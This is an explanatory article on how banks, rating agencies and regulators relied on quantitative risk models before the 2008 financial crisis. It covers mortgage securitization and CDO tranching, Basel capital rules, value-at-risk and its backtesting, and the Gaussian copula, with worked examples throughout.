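# Overreliance on quantitative risk models before the 2008 financial crisis

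## Mortgage securities, credit ratings and bank capital before the crisis

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 began with losses on American home loans and spread to banks and insurers around the world. Before the crisis, banks, credit rating agencies and regulators had come to rely on mathematical models that gave precise figures for the risk of trading positions and mortgage securities. These figures greatly understated the chance of very large losses occurring in many places at once. The errors came partly from the models themselves and partly from people who fed them poor information, used them beyond their purpose or overruled them, and the mixture differs from case to case. This section explains what the securities were, what their ratings meant, and why a bank could borrow more against assets rated or modelled as safe.

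### From home loans to bonds

Until the early 1970s, an American bank or savings association that made a mortgage loan usually funded it with deposits and kept it until the borrower had repaid it. Securitization replaced this with a chain of sales. The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to investigate the crisis, described the steps in *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010). An originator lends to households. A sponsor, often an investment bank, buys the loans and transfers them to a special purpose vehicle, a legal shell created to hold them. The vehicle pays for the loans by selling bonds to investors, who then receive the borrowers' monthly payments. These bonds are called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS).

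Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies created by the federal government, securitized mortgages on a large scale and guaranteed that investors would be paid even if borrowers stopped paying. Private firms issued the securities discussed here, typically without such a guarantee. Many were backed by subprime loans, which went to people with poor credit scores. Private firms securitized between 8 and 12 percent of new US home lending until 2003 and 38 percent in 2006, according to the Commission staff's figures.

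Without a guarantor, investors' protection depended on how the vehicle structured its bonds. It issued them in classes, or tranches, ranked by priority. Borrowers' payments go to the top tranche first and then to each one below it, while losses start with the bottom tranche and move up. The staff's illustrative vehicle has 92 percent of its bonds in a AAA tranche (the highest credit rating), 3 percent in AA, 4 percent in BBB, and 1 percent in a residual tranche, whose holders get whatever is left over. If the mortgages lose 4 percent of their principal, the first percentage point wipes out the residual tranche. The other three fall on the BBB tranche, whose holders lose 75 percent of their principal, and the AA and AAA holders lose nothing. The table adds a milder and a worse outcome, calculated from the same shares.

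| Tranche | Share of bonds | Loss if the pool loses 2% | Loss if the pool loses 4% | Loss if the pool loses 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 92% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AA | 3% | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| BBB | 4% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Residual | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real deals had further cushions. The pool often held more in loans than the vehicle owed on its bonds (over-collateralization), and the mortgages paid a higher interest rate than the bonds (excess spread). A BBB tranche was therefore sturdier than the table suggests, until those cushions ran out. The tranches' shares also varied, and AAA tranches make up 80 percent in another of the staff's balance sheets, for a typical RMBS.

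The total losses in a mortgage deal depend on the loans, however the deal is structured. In the prospectus for a 2006 deal built on loans from the lender New Century, Goldman Sachs told buyers to expect that a "substantial portion" of the loans would be exceptions to the lender's own guidelines. An analyst who assumed that the loans met those guidelines would have made an error before running any model.

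### Bonds made from other bonds

BBB tranches were hard to sell because their holders would be among the first to take losses. Bankers responded by creating the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), another vehicle that buys such tranches from many different RMBS and issues its own tranches against them. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Commission's 2011 final report, quotes the Credit Suisse banker Joe Donovan as telling a conference of his colleagues, "So we created the investor." A CDO that holds mainly RMBS and similar bonds is called an ABS CDO (for "asset-backed securities"), and one made from BBB tranches is called a mezzanine CDO. In the Commission staff's balance sheet for a mezzanine CDO, 76 percent of the bonds the CDO issues are rated AAA, although none of the assets in its pool are.

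An example shows how that could be reasonable and how it could go badly wrong. Suppose a CDO holds equal amounts of the BBB tranche from 100 different RMBS, each arranged as in the table. If ten of the mortgage pools lose enough to wipe out their BBB tranches and the other ninety BBB tranches lose nothing, the CDO loses 10 percent of its assets. Tranches below AAA make up 24 percent of its bonds, so they absorb the whole loss. If instead every pool loses 4 percent, each BBB tranche loses 75 percent, and so does the CDO. The first 24 points of that loss wipe out the CDO's lower tranches. The remaining 51 points fall on the AAA bonds, which make up 76 percent of the total, so the AAA holders lose two thirds of their money. If every pool loses 5 percent, they lose all of it. In all three cases, holders of the original RMBS's AAA tranches lose nothing.

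The safety of a CDO therefore depends on whether its assets are likely to fail together. For the first CDOs, it was reasonable to expect that they would not. Drexel Burnham Lambert, the investment bank of the financier Michael Milken, built them from the junk bonds of different companies, so pooling reduced the harm any one failure could do. Later managers mixed mortgages with aircraft leases, mobile-home loans and mutual fund fees. When several of these performed poorly, many in the industry concluded that no manager could be expert in so many fields, and they turned to nonprime mortgages, which seemed to have a good record. They made that choice by judgment, not because a model required it, and it removed much of the variety that had justified pooling. The rating agencies nevertheless continued to accept the securities firms' argument that if one mortgage security failed, a second had only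 a very small chance of failing at the same time.

Over time, other CDOs became the main buyers of CDOs' middle tranches, which added a third layer of bonds on top of the same kind of loan. The banks that arranged the deals, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, often kept the super-senior tranche, which ranks above the other AAA bonds and bears losses last.

### Two bonds and their correlation

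The Commission's staff illustrated the effect of correlation with two bonds, each of which defaults with probability 0.5. A pool of the two bonds backs two tranches. The junior tranche takes the loss from the first default, and the senior tranche loses only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the senior tranche is half as risky as either bond. If they are perfectly correlated, the bonds default together or not at all, so the senior tranche fails with probability 0.5 and is as risky as either bond.

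Between these extremes lies a simple formula. Where each bond defaults with probability *p* and the correlation between the two defaults is ρ, the probability that both default is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at one-half, this comes to 0.25 + 0.25ρ, so a default correlation of 0.5 gives the senior tranche a 37.5 percent chance of loss. The average loss on the whole pool is one bond whatever the correlation, but as ρ rises, more of that loss falls on the senior holders and less on the junior ones.

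The effect of correlation is much stronger when defaults are rarer than the 50 percent rate used for illustration. If *p* is 5 percent, both bonds default one time in 400 when they are independent and one time in 20 when they are perfectly correlated. Someone who knows each bond's default rate exactly can therefore still misjudge the senior tranche's risk by a factor of twenty.

### What a rating claims and what a credit default swap promises

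Most investors left that estimate to three rating agencies: Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The sponsor of a deal chose the agencies and paid them. They grade debt from AAA through AA and A to BBB, the lowest "investment grade", and then to BB and below. A rating is an agency's opinion about credit risk, the risk that the holder won't receive the money the bond promises. The agencies rated mortgage securities by modelling the probability distribution of the cash that would flow to each tranche. A rating doesn't forecast a bond's market price, which can fall sharply long before anyone misses a payment.

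Rating agencies used the same letter grades for companies and for tranches of mortgage securities. According to the Commission's *FCIC Press Conference Transcript* (2011), Moody's rated 45,000 mortgage securities AAA between 2000 and 2007, while only six US companies held that rating at the start of 2011. The count alone is weak evidence that the ratings were wrong, since tranching does produce bonds that are safer than the underlying loans, but it gives an idea of how much money depended on one method being right.

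An investor who wanted more assurance than a rating could buy a credit default swap (CDS), in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays out if a named debt defaults. The insurance group AIG was the most prominent seller of swaps on CDO tranches. The tranches it covered looked almost free of risk, but the risk had moved to AIG, and the protection depended on AIG's ability to pay. The buyer of a swap also doesn't need to own the debt it covers. Bankers used this to build synthetic CDOs, which hold swaps on mortgage bonds instead of the bonds themselves, so the total amount at stake on a set of mortgages could exceed the value of the mortgages.

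### How risk figures set capital requirements

Capital rules gave banks their own reason to want highly rated assets. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its assets with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which, unlike borrowed money, can absorb losses. Before the crisis, the basic requirement was 8 cents of capital for each dollar of an asset, multiplied by that asset's risk weight. An asset with a weight of 100 percent required the full 8 cents, while certain home loans had a weight of 50 percent and required 4.

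In November 2001 four US agencies, the Federal Reserve among them, tied the weights for securitization tranches to credit ratings. Their rule appeared in the Federal Register as *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001) and took effect on 1 January 2002. It gave AAA and AA tranches a weight of 20 percent, A tranches 50, BBB tranches 100 and BB tranches 200. A AAA tranche thus needed 1.6 cents of capital per dollar. Put the other way round, one dollar of capital could support $12.50 of BBB tranches, $25 of home loans or $62.50 of AAA tranches, with borrowing to cover the rest. (US banks also had to meet a separate leverage requirement that took no account of risk weights.)

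The lower capital requirement for AAA tranches made some sense for an RMBS, since other investors would take losses before the AAA holder. It is harder to defend for a mezzanine CDO. A bank needed $8 million of capital to hold $100 million of BBB tranches, but only $1.6 million to hold $100 million of AAA bonds from a CDO backed only by BBB tranches. The fivefold difference depended on the rating agencies' view of how likely the BBB tranches were to default together.

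Several commenters on the draft rule objected that ratings were not meant to measure risk for capital purposes and might be unreliable for that use, and that an agency has a conflict of interest when the bank that wants the rating pays for it. The regulators replied that investors relied on ratings, and that this reliance disciplined the agencies and gave regulators confidence in the ratings. They reserved the power to override a rating, and they made banks use the lowest rating on a traded tranche to discourage shopping for a lenient agency. But their main argument assumed that investors were checking the ratings. Wing Chau, a CDO manager, told the Commission that he had relied on the rating agencies and that the stability of their ratings had lulled him and many others. If investors bought securities because they trusted the agencies, their purchases were not evidence that the agencies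 were reliable.

For trading positions, regulators went further and let banks calculate risk with their own models. The Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors from the main industrial countries, described the rules in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). A bank could use its internal model to compute value-at-risk (VaR), here the loss that a portfolio was expected, with 99 percent probability, not to exceed over ten trading days. The capital requirement was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the last sixty days. A bank with an average VaR of $50 million would normally need $150 million in capital, but only $75 million if its model produced half the VaR.

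Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high, and some told the Basel Committee that their models were precise enough not to need one. The Committee kept it, citing several weaknesses in the models. Market prices have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves are more common than the usual statistical assumptions allow. Correlations can change abruptly. Models cannot adequately capture exceptional events, and a model based on a short and unusually calm period can produce a very low estimate of risk. Supervisors therefore knew the main weaknesses more than a decade before the crisis. Multiplying a model's estimate helps when the estimate is somewhat too low, but it does not account for risks the model leaves out. In *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework*, written after the crisis had begun, the Committee identified banks' trading books as an important source of losses and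 of the build-up of leverage, and attributed this largely to key risks that the 1996 framework had not captured.

Regulators moved more slowly with ordinary credit risk. The American rule of 2001 let banks use their internal ratings for only one narrow class of unrated exposure, and never for a risk weight below 100 percent, because regulators saw that banks would have an incentive to rate their own assets in whatever way lowered their capital requirements. In *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and other agencies adopted the international Basel II framework, which required some banks, and allowed others, to base their credit-risk capital on internal ratings.

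### The course of the crisis

US house prices peaked in 2006. Wall Street kept creating mortgage-related securities as the housing market fell, more than $1.6 trillion of them from that autumn on, by the Commission's count. Subprime borrowers began to default in large numbers in many regions at once, and in July 2007 the rating agencies started to downgrade mortgage securities en masse. Over the following year, losses mounted at the banks that had kept super-senior tranches and at the firms that had sold protection on them. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the US government rescued AIG, which was close to collapse. As the Commission later described it, lenders could not see which institutions were exposed to which. Credit markets seized up, and a deep recession followed.

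## Value-at-risk as the main measure of trading risk

In 1996 the Basel Committee let banks calculate trading capital with internal models based on value-at-risk (VaR), a measure many of them already used. Derivatives dealers had pioneered VaR in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to GlobalCapital's *Limitations Of Value At Risk & Introducing Conditional VaR*. In 1994 J.P. Morgan published its own version, RiskMetrics, with market data that other firms could use to run it. VaR expresses the risk of all the bonds, currencies, shares and options on a trading floor as one sum of money, so managers could compare traders or companies on the same scale.

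The Committee had begun in April 1993 with a standard formula for every bank. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed in a draft of April 1995. The final version gave banks more freedom than the draft by letting them count the benefit of diversification across risks such as interest rates and share prices, as long as supervisors found their method of measuring correlations sound. Supervisors in the main industrial countries had until the end of 1997 to put the rules into effect.

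### A quantile and three ways to estimate it

Let *L* be the loss on a portfolio over a set period. The 99 percent VaR is the smallest amount *v* for which

P(*L* ≤ *v*) ≥ 0.99.

VaR is a quantile of the distribution of losses, here the 99th percentile. A bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. The bank cannot observe the distribution, so it has to estimate it, and there are three common methods.

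The variance-covariance method starts from the volatility of each asset, meaning the standard deviation of its daily price changes, and the correlation between each pair of assets. If the bank holds an amount *w* of each asset, with volatility σ and pairwise correlations ρ, the variance of the whole portfolio is

σ*ₚ*² = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢwⱼ*σ*ᵢ*σ*ⱼ*ρ*ᵢⱼ*.

The method then assumes that gains and losses follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, whose 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations from the mean. VaR is therefore 2.33σₚ. Two $100 million holdings with daily volatility of 1 percent each have a combined VaR of $3.3 million if they are uncorrelated and $4.7 million if they always move together. A portfolio of 75 securities requires 2,775 pairwise correlations.

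Historical simulation doesn't assume that returns follow a bell curve. The bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days. The 99 percent VaR is roughly the fifth-worst result. The estimate can't reflect market moves that didn't occur in that period.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst chooses a distribution for market prices and a computer draws thousands of random scenarios from it, revaluing the portfolio each time. The method suits options, whose value doesn't move in proportion to the price of the underlying asset. The result still depends on the distribution the analyst chose.

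These choices can change the risk estimate substantially. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, cited tests in which common models gave risk estimates that differed by a factor of five. The variance-covariance method, which underlies RiskMetrics, performed worst, and no model was clearly best.

### From daily volatility to capital

Suppose a bank holds $100 million of assets with a daily volatility of 1 percent. One standard deviation is $1 million, so the one-day VaR is 2.33 × $1 million, or about $2.3 million.

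The Basel rules required a ten-day VaR, which the Committee allowed banks to calculate by scaling up the one-day VaR. Most banks multiplied it by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which gives $7.4 million. At the minimum multiplier of three, and with VaR steady over the previous sixty days, the capital requirement is about $22 million.

The square-root rule works because the variances of independent daily changes add, so ten days have ten times the variance of one day and √10 times the standard deviation. Daníelsson and colleagues pointed out that the rule is valid only under strong conditions, including normal returns and constant volatility. In a crisis, volatility rises and one bad day often follows another, so a ten-day loss can be much larger than the rule implies.

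### Losses beyond the 99th percentile

Now consider a position that has a 0.5 percent chance of losing $100 million on any day and otherwise loses nothing. The probability of no loss is 99.5 percent, which already exceeds 99 percent, so the position's VaR is zero. Its VaR would also be zero if the possible loss were $10 billion. Yet the expected loss is $500,000 a day, or $125 million over a year of 250 trading days. (Three independent positions of this kind have a combined VaR of $100 million, although each has a VaR of zero. This failure of "subadditivity" later became one argument for replacing the measure.)

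A trader can deliberately push possible losses past the 99th percentile by selling options that pay out only after an extreme market move, and collects a steady fee for doing so. Daníelsson and colleagues warned that banks could legitimately lower their capital requirements in this way. Insuring or holding a super-senior tranche is similar, since the insurer or holder collects a small regular payment and loses money only in very bad outcomes.

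The Basel Committee noted in 1996 that banks' models generally failed to capture default risk on individual securities, and it kept a separate minimum charge for that risk. But even a perfect estimate of VaR at the 99th percentile would give no information about the size of the losses beyond it.

### Calm years and low estimates

A VaR estimate depends on the period of past data used. The Committee required at least one year, as a compromise between a short window, which might cover only calm markets, and a long one, which would respond slowly to market changes. According to Daníelsson and colleagues, the one-year minimum became the maximum in practice, even though windows of about ten years gave more precise forecasts.

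If a quiet year cuts the measured volatility of the $100 million portfolio from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, VaR falls by half, and the capital requirement drops from $22 million to $11 million although the bank holds the same assets. The bank can also double its holdings and stay within its old VaR limit. If volatility then returns to 1 percent, losses exceed the outdated VaR on about 12 percent of trading days, or about 30 days a year, until the estimate reflects the new data.

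Calm markets encourage risk-taking, which can in turn contribute to the calm. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* describes how financial institutions' active trading in good times lowers measured volatility while making extreme outcomes larger. On this account, a low VaR before a crisis is worse than uninformative, because firms respond to it by building up positions they will later have to sell.

### When many firms follow the same measure

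In *Endogenous Risk* (2002), Danielsson and Shin used London's Millennium Bridge to explain why. When the footbridge opened in June 2000, thousands of people crowded onto it, and within moments it began to sway violently. The engineers had apparently treated each person's steps as independent, which made the chance of a thousand people walking in step look negligible. But when the bridge moved, everyone shifted their weight at the same time to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further and made them shift again. Later tests found that the movement grew sharply once more than 156 people were on the bridge.

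Danielsson and Shin use the term endogenous risk for shocks that the financial system itself generates and amplifies. A standard VaR model treats price changes as exogenous, meaning that traders' own actions do not affect them. This assumption is less accurate when many traders hold similar positions and respond to losses in the same way. When prices fall, measured volatility rises and pushes banks over their VaR limits. The banks sell assets to get back under the limits, which lowers prices further, raises VaR at every other bank with the same assets, and sets off another round of sales.

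A VaR limit also affects investors who normally buy when others are desperate to sell, and who might have stopped the fall. In simulations cited by Daníelsson and colleagues, VaR rules reduced these investors' capacity to buy, which made price falls deeper and longer and could cause the collapse of a market that would otherwise have survived.

The historical evidence supports the general mechanism better than a special role for VaR, because the sell-offs of 1987 and 1998 did not require anyone to use VaR. Portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares automatically as they fell, was to blame for the stock market crash of October 1987. Over the three trading days before the crash, the insurers' formulas called for about $12 billion of sales, but the insurers sold only $4 billion, leaving a large backlog for Monday morning. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and its many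 imitators had borrowed heavily to make similar trades, and lenders' demands for more collateral forced them to sell together.

The Basel formula also gave some protection. Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a well-known book on VaR, argued that capital requirements should change smoothly over time, and the formula's sixty-day average has this effect. If a bank's VaR doubles overnight, the average is only a sixth higher after ten days. But a bank's internal limits usually apply to today's VaR, so traders may have to sell long before the capital requirement catches up. In *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand described the crisis of 2007–2009 as a "live laboratory" for such episodes: measured risks rose as prices fell, and firms responded by cutting their exposures further.

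### Checking the figures against losses

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) gave supervisors a way to check VaR models. A bank compares each day's VaR with the profit or loss that followed and counts the days when the loss exceeded VaR, which are called exceptions. An accurate 99 percent model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. The Committee divided the results into three zones. The last three columns of the table show how often models of different quality would fall in each zone if exceptions on different days were independent.

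| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Model covers 99% of days | Covers 98% | Covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40–3.85 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | under 0.1% | 3% | 22% |

The Committee acknowledged that a year of data cannot reliably separate good models from bad ones. A model that covers only 98 percent of days, and so produces twice as many exceptions as it should, still has a 44 percent chance of landing in the green zone. Supervisors could also consider the size of each loss, but the zones depend only on the number of exceptions. The position with a 0.5 percent daily chance of losing $100 million would finish in the green zone in about 99 years out of 100.

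In the yellow zone, a bank could avoid the higher multiplier by showing that its model was fundamentally sound, because the Committee did not want to penalise banks for bad luck. Even in the red zone, the Committee allowed a rare excuse, a "major regime shift" that changed many volatilities and correlations at once. This was statistically reasonable, since ten exceptions with a common cause are weaker evidence against a model than ten separate ones. But it also meant that the test had an exemption for the type of event in which capital mattered most.

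The crisis began to show up in banks' disclosures in the third quarter of 2007. The counts of VAR exceptions below come from *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a report in Risk magazine. European banks generally used a 99 percent confidence level and most American banks used 95 percent, so the last column gives the number of exceptions expected from an accurate model in one quarter.

| Bank | VaR level | Exceptions, third quarter of 2007 | Expected in a quarter |
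|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 |

UBS had enough exceptions in three months to pass the red-zone threshold for a whole year. If its daily results had followed a bell curve centred on zero, exceptions on a quarter of all days would mean that true volatility was about three and a half times the model's estimate. Steady losses on the same positions could produce a similar count with a smaller error in volatility. Merrill Lynch admitted that its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", and Credit Suisse said it would revise its models to assume higher correlations.

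These were UBS's first exceptions since 1998. An accurate model would have produced about twenty between 1999 and 2006, so UBS's figures were almost certainly too high for ordinary days before they became far too low. Goldman had only one exception in the first half of 2007, when about six would have been normal. One possible reason is that daily results included fee income, which the Committee had warned in 1996 could hide problems in a model. Supervisors placed banks with too few exceptions in the same green zone as banks with the right number, so a long record without exceptions could look like a success.

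Lehman's count of exceptions was exactly what an accurate model would produce, and Lehman failed a year later. Another Risk article, *Exceptions to the rule*, concluded that exceptions could not predict bank failures or distress. They measure whether a bank's trading losses match its VaR, and a bank can fail because of assets outside the trading book or because lenders refuse to renew its loans. Campbell reported in *The risk of value-at-risk* that both VaR and the number of exceptions rose sharply at the leading banks in 2008. VaR rose most steeply in the last quarter, as the models adjusted to turbulence that had already arrived.

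### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, explained why one of the firm's hedge funds had lost 27 percent since the start of the year. He said Goldman was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Press commentators took this to mean events that should happen once in 100,000 years.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated the actual probability of a 25-sigma event under a bell curve. Standard software returned zero for such a small probability, so they had to write their own function. The middle column below shows their results. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for a fat-tailed distribution, Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same volatility.

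| Size of daily loss | Bell curve: one day in every | Fat-tailed distribution: one day in every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 days | 49 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 standard deviations | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 8 standard deviations | 6 trillion years | 10 years |
| 25 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 300 years |

Dowd and colleagues considered the objection that real losses have fat tails and dismissed it as true but irrelevant. They argued that moving the decimal point by a hundred places would make no practical difference. The right-hand column suggests they were wrong, because with fat enough tails a 25-standard-deviation loss goes from impossible to rare. The first row shows that the two distributions are nearly identical for losses of two standard deviations, so a bank with a year or two of ordinary data has little chance of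 telling which one it faces.

Fat tails still don't explain why such losses occurred "several days in a row". If each day were independent, even the fat-tailed distribution would produce two of them on consecutive days only once in about 22 million years. A better explanation is that volatility had changed, that the positions were losing money for a shared reason, or both, as would happen if firms with similar holdings were forced to sell.

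Nassim Taleb, a former options trader and longstanding critic of VaR, made a related argument about LTCM in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). After the fund collapsed, at least two partners called it a "10 sigma" (ten-standard-deviation) event. Taleb replied using Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a theory in light of new evidence. A loss that large has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ under the bell curve and 2 × 10⁻⁴ under the fat-tailed distribution in the table. If someone initially thought the bell curve a million times more likely to be right, one such loss would reduce the odds in its favour to less than one in ten trillion. A firm's report of a 25-standard-deviation loss is therefore strong evidence that its estimate of the standard deviation, or the bell curve itself, is wrong, and very little evidence of bad luck.

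### Warnings and the case for the defence

Taleb had made much the same point ten years before the crisis. In *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996), an interview with the magazine Derivatives Strategy, he attacked financial engineering, and Jorion defended VaR against him. Taleb replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997) that markets had repeatedly moved by 7 to 30 standard deviations, and that any fair test would reject the models before accepting such a run of rare events.

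Despite the tone of their exchange, Taleb and Jorion agreed on many core points, by Taleb's own account, and differed mainly over what to do. Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted firms to stop using it in its current form. Taleb objected mainly to its precision. An estimate of a rare loss has a large margin of error, which grows with every security added to the portfolio, yet managers receive a single figure. He preferred statements such as "if these two prices reach these levels, we will lose $150,000", with no probability attached. He also predicted that VaR would become "the alibi bankers will give shareholders" when large losses came, and Viniar's remark was close to such an alibi.

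Some of Taleb's other claims are weaker. He held that nothing truly harmful can be predictable, but if so, his lists of scenarios would also miss the next disaster. Jorion's side also made the practical argument that VaR could have prevented the losses at Orange County in California and at Procter & Gamble. Taleb answered that both cases came from extreme leverage, which a clerk could have spotted with an abacus. That may be true, but the organisations had not spotted it, and a routine that required somebody to add up the positions might have helped.

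The best argument for VaR is that calculating it for the whole firm requires a bank to gather its positions from every desk and office, and backtesting then gives the bank a reason to investigate when the figure is wrong. The Basel Committee's list of possible causes of an exception starts with mundane errors, such as an overseas office reporting its positions incorrectly or a computer dividing by 250 when it should divide by 225. VaR can reveal such mistakes when they would otherwise go unnoticed. It doesn't need to describe disasters to be useful in this way. A 99 percent VaR concerns losses that a trading desk should see two or three times a year, and a manager can use it to compare desks or notice that one has suddenly taken on more risk.

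The argument is much less persuasive for capital requirements. Daníelsson and six colleagues made this objection in May 2001, when the Committee proposed to extend the use of internal models under Basel II. They wrote that capital exists to prevent bank failures and systemic crises, which do not happen 2.5 times a year. The group recommended methods designed for extreme losses and did not oppose regulation or statistics. They urged the Committee to "reconsider before it is too late" because they thought the proposals would make crises more likely, partly by pushing banks towards similar models and trades.

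Regulators themselves chose to base capital rules on value-at-risk (VaR), a measure of ordinary losses. They multiplied VaR by three to set capital requirements, but this still left too little capital to cover larger losses on positions whose measured VaR was close to zero.

After the crisis, Jorion asked whether UBS's $19 billion of losses on mortgage securities in 2007 showed that its risk management had failed. A large loss alone doesn't prove failure, since a bank may understand a risk, accept it and be unlucky. Sixteen days in one quarter when losses exceeded value-at-risk are better evidence, but they don't show whether the fault lay in the formula, the data or the positions staff had left out of the calculation.

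## The Gaussian copula and the pricing of pooled credit risk

Banks estimate value-at-risk from daily price changes, about 250 a year for each asset on a trading desk. A pool of loans or bonds provides much less data, because its risk depends on how often borrowers default together, and most borrowers never default. The usual solution was the Gaussian copula, a formula that combines separate default probabilities into one joint distribution. It became notorious after the crisis, when Wired magazine ran *Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009) under the headline "The Formula that Killed Wall Street". The article blamed the copula for bringing down the financial system.

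### Too few defaults to learn from

*The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (2014), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears, draws on 114 interviews with people who worked in or around credit derivatives. It gives roughly 2 percent as a typical estimate of the chance that a BBB-rated company defaults within five years. If two such companies defaulted independently, both would default in one five-year period out of 2,500. No record of defaults is long enough to show how far the true frequency for a particular pair differs from that, and a pool of 100 companies contains 4,950 pairs. Yet investors needed an estimate of correlation, because it determines how much of a pool's losses reach the senior tranche.

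Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who had left Czechoslovakia after the Soviet invasion, developed the first model of this kind between 1987 and 1991. It grew out of his work for a firm that wanted banks to swap some of their loans for shares in a much larger pool. The banks weren't interested, but setting terms for such a swap had required Vasicek to estimate the chance of many defaults at once. He had almost no data, so he chose the most familiar assumptions. He assumed that the value of each company's assets fluctuates at random, and that a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve extended to many variables, describes how the companies' fluctuations are related. J.P. Morgan used the same framework in CreditMetrics, its 1997 software for measuring credit risk.

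David Li, a statistician who had also trained as an actuary, began working on default correlation at the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce, on a trading desk that sold contracts paying out on the first default among a handful of companies. He told Puccetti and Scherer (2018), in *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome*, that he first let each company's default rate vary randomly over time. That model was slow, had more parameters than the traders wanted and didn't match market prices. Li concluded that even a strong correlation between default rates produces only a weak correlation between defaults. Das, Duffie and colleagues (2006), in *Common Failings*, later found that correlated default rates could not fully explain the clustering of US corporate defaults between 1979 and 2004.

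Li found a better approach in life insurance. Insurers priced annuities for married couples as if the two deaths were independent, although people are more likely to die soon after losing a spouse. A former colleague of Li's had helped to correct for this "broken heart" effect with a copula, which lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5 percent. Li treated a default as the death of a company. If *F*ᴀ(*t*) is the probability that company A defaults by time *t*, and *F*ʙ(*t*) is the same for company B, a copula is a function *C* that gives the probability of both:

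P(both default by *t*) = *C*(*F*ᴀ(*t*), *F*ʙ(*t*)).

The Gaussian version converts each probability into a point on a bell curve and then reads the joint probability from a two-variable normal distribution with correlation γ:

*C*(*u*, *v*) = N₂(N⁻¹(*u*), N⁻¹(*v*); γ).

Here N⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution N, so N⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, the point with 5 percent of the distribution below it.

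Li published the method in 2000 in *On Default Correlation*. It let an analyst work out each company's chance of default from the price of its bonds, and then separately choose a copula to link the companies. It also dealt with the timing of defaults, whereas CreditMetrics covered a single period. Li showed that CreditMetrics already used a Gaussian copula without calling it one. He discussed several other copulas and has since said that he wasn't specifically recommending the Gaussian. In his view, it prevailed because it was simple and because its correlation could be interpreted economically, as the correlation between companies' asset values.

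### One common factor and one correlation

Li's method allowed a different correlation for every pair of companies. Traders preferred a simpler version with a single correlation ρ. It gives each company *i* a score

*Xᵢ* = √ρ *M* + √(1 − ρ) *Zᵢ*.

*M* is a common factor, usually interpreted as the state of the economy, and *Zᵢ* is a factor specific to the company. All the factors are independent and follow the standard bell curve. With these weights, each score also follows the standard bell curve, and any two scores have correlation ρ.

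A company defaults if its score falls below a threshold. If its default probability *p* is 5 percent, the threshold is −1.645. The correlation between the scores, ρ, is much higher than the default correlation. With *p* at 5 percent, a ρ of 0.20 implies a default correlation of only about 0.06.

Once the value of *M* is known, the remaining differences between companies are independent, so each company defaults with probability

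*p*(*M*) = N((N⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ *M*) / √(1 − ρ)).

With *p* at 5 percent and ρ at 0.20, this probability is 3 percent in an average economy (*M* = 0), 9 percent at *M* = −1, 20 percent at *M* = −2 and 37 percent at *M* = −3.

In a very large pool of equal loans, the companies' individual luck averages out, and the share that default is simply *p*(*M*). If lenders recover nothing after a default, this is also the share of the pool they lose. Losses therefore exceed a level *x* whenever *M* is low enough, which gives the formula Vasicek found:

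P(*L* > *x*) = N((N⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − ρ) N⁻¹(*x*)) / √ρ).

With *p* again at 5 percent and ρ at 0.20, the formula gives a 2.3 percent chance of losing more than 20 percent of the pool. Since N⁻¹(0.20) = −0.842, the numerator is −1.645 + 0.894 × 0.842 = −0.892. Dividing by √0.20, or 0.447, gives −1.99, and 2.3 percent of the area under the bell curve lies below that point. The table repeats the calculation for other inputs.

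| Default probability | Chance of losing over 20% of the pool at ρ = 0.05 | At ρ = 0.20 | At ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 12% | 15% |
| 15% | 17% | 26% | 27% |

Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.20 makes a large loss about 200 times more likely. Doubling the default probability at the lower correlation has nearly the same effect. Someone who worries only about the correlation can therefore miss an equally serious error in the default probability, which the formula takes as given.

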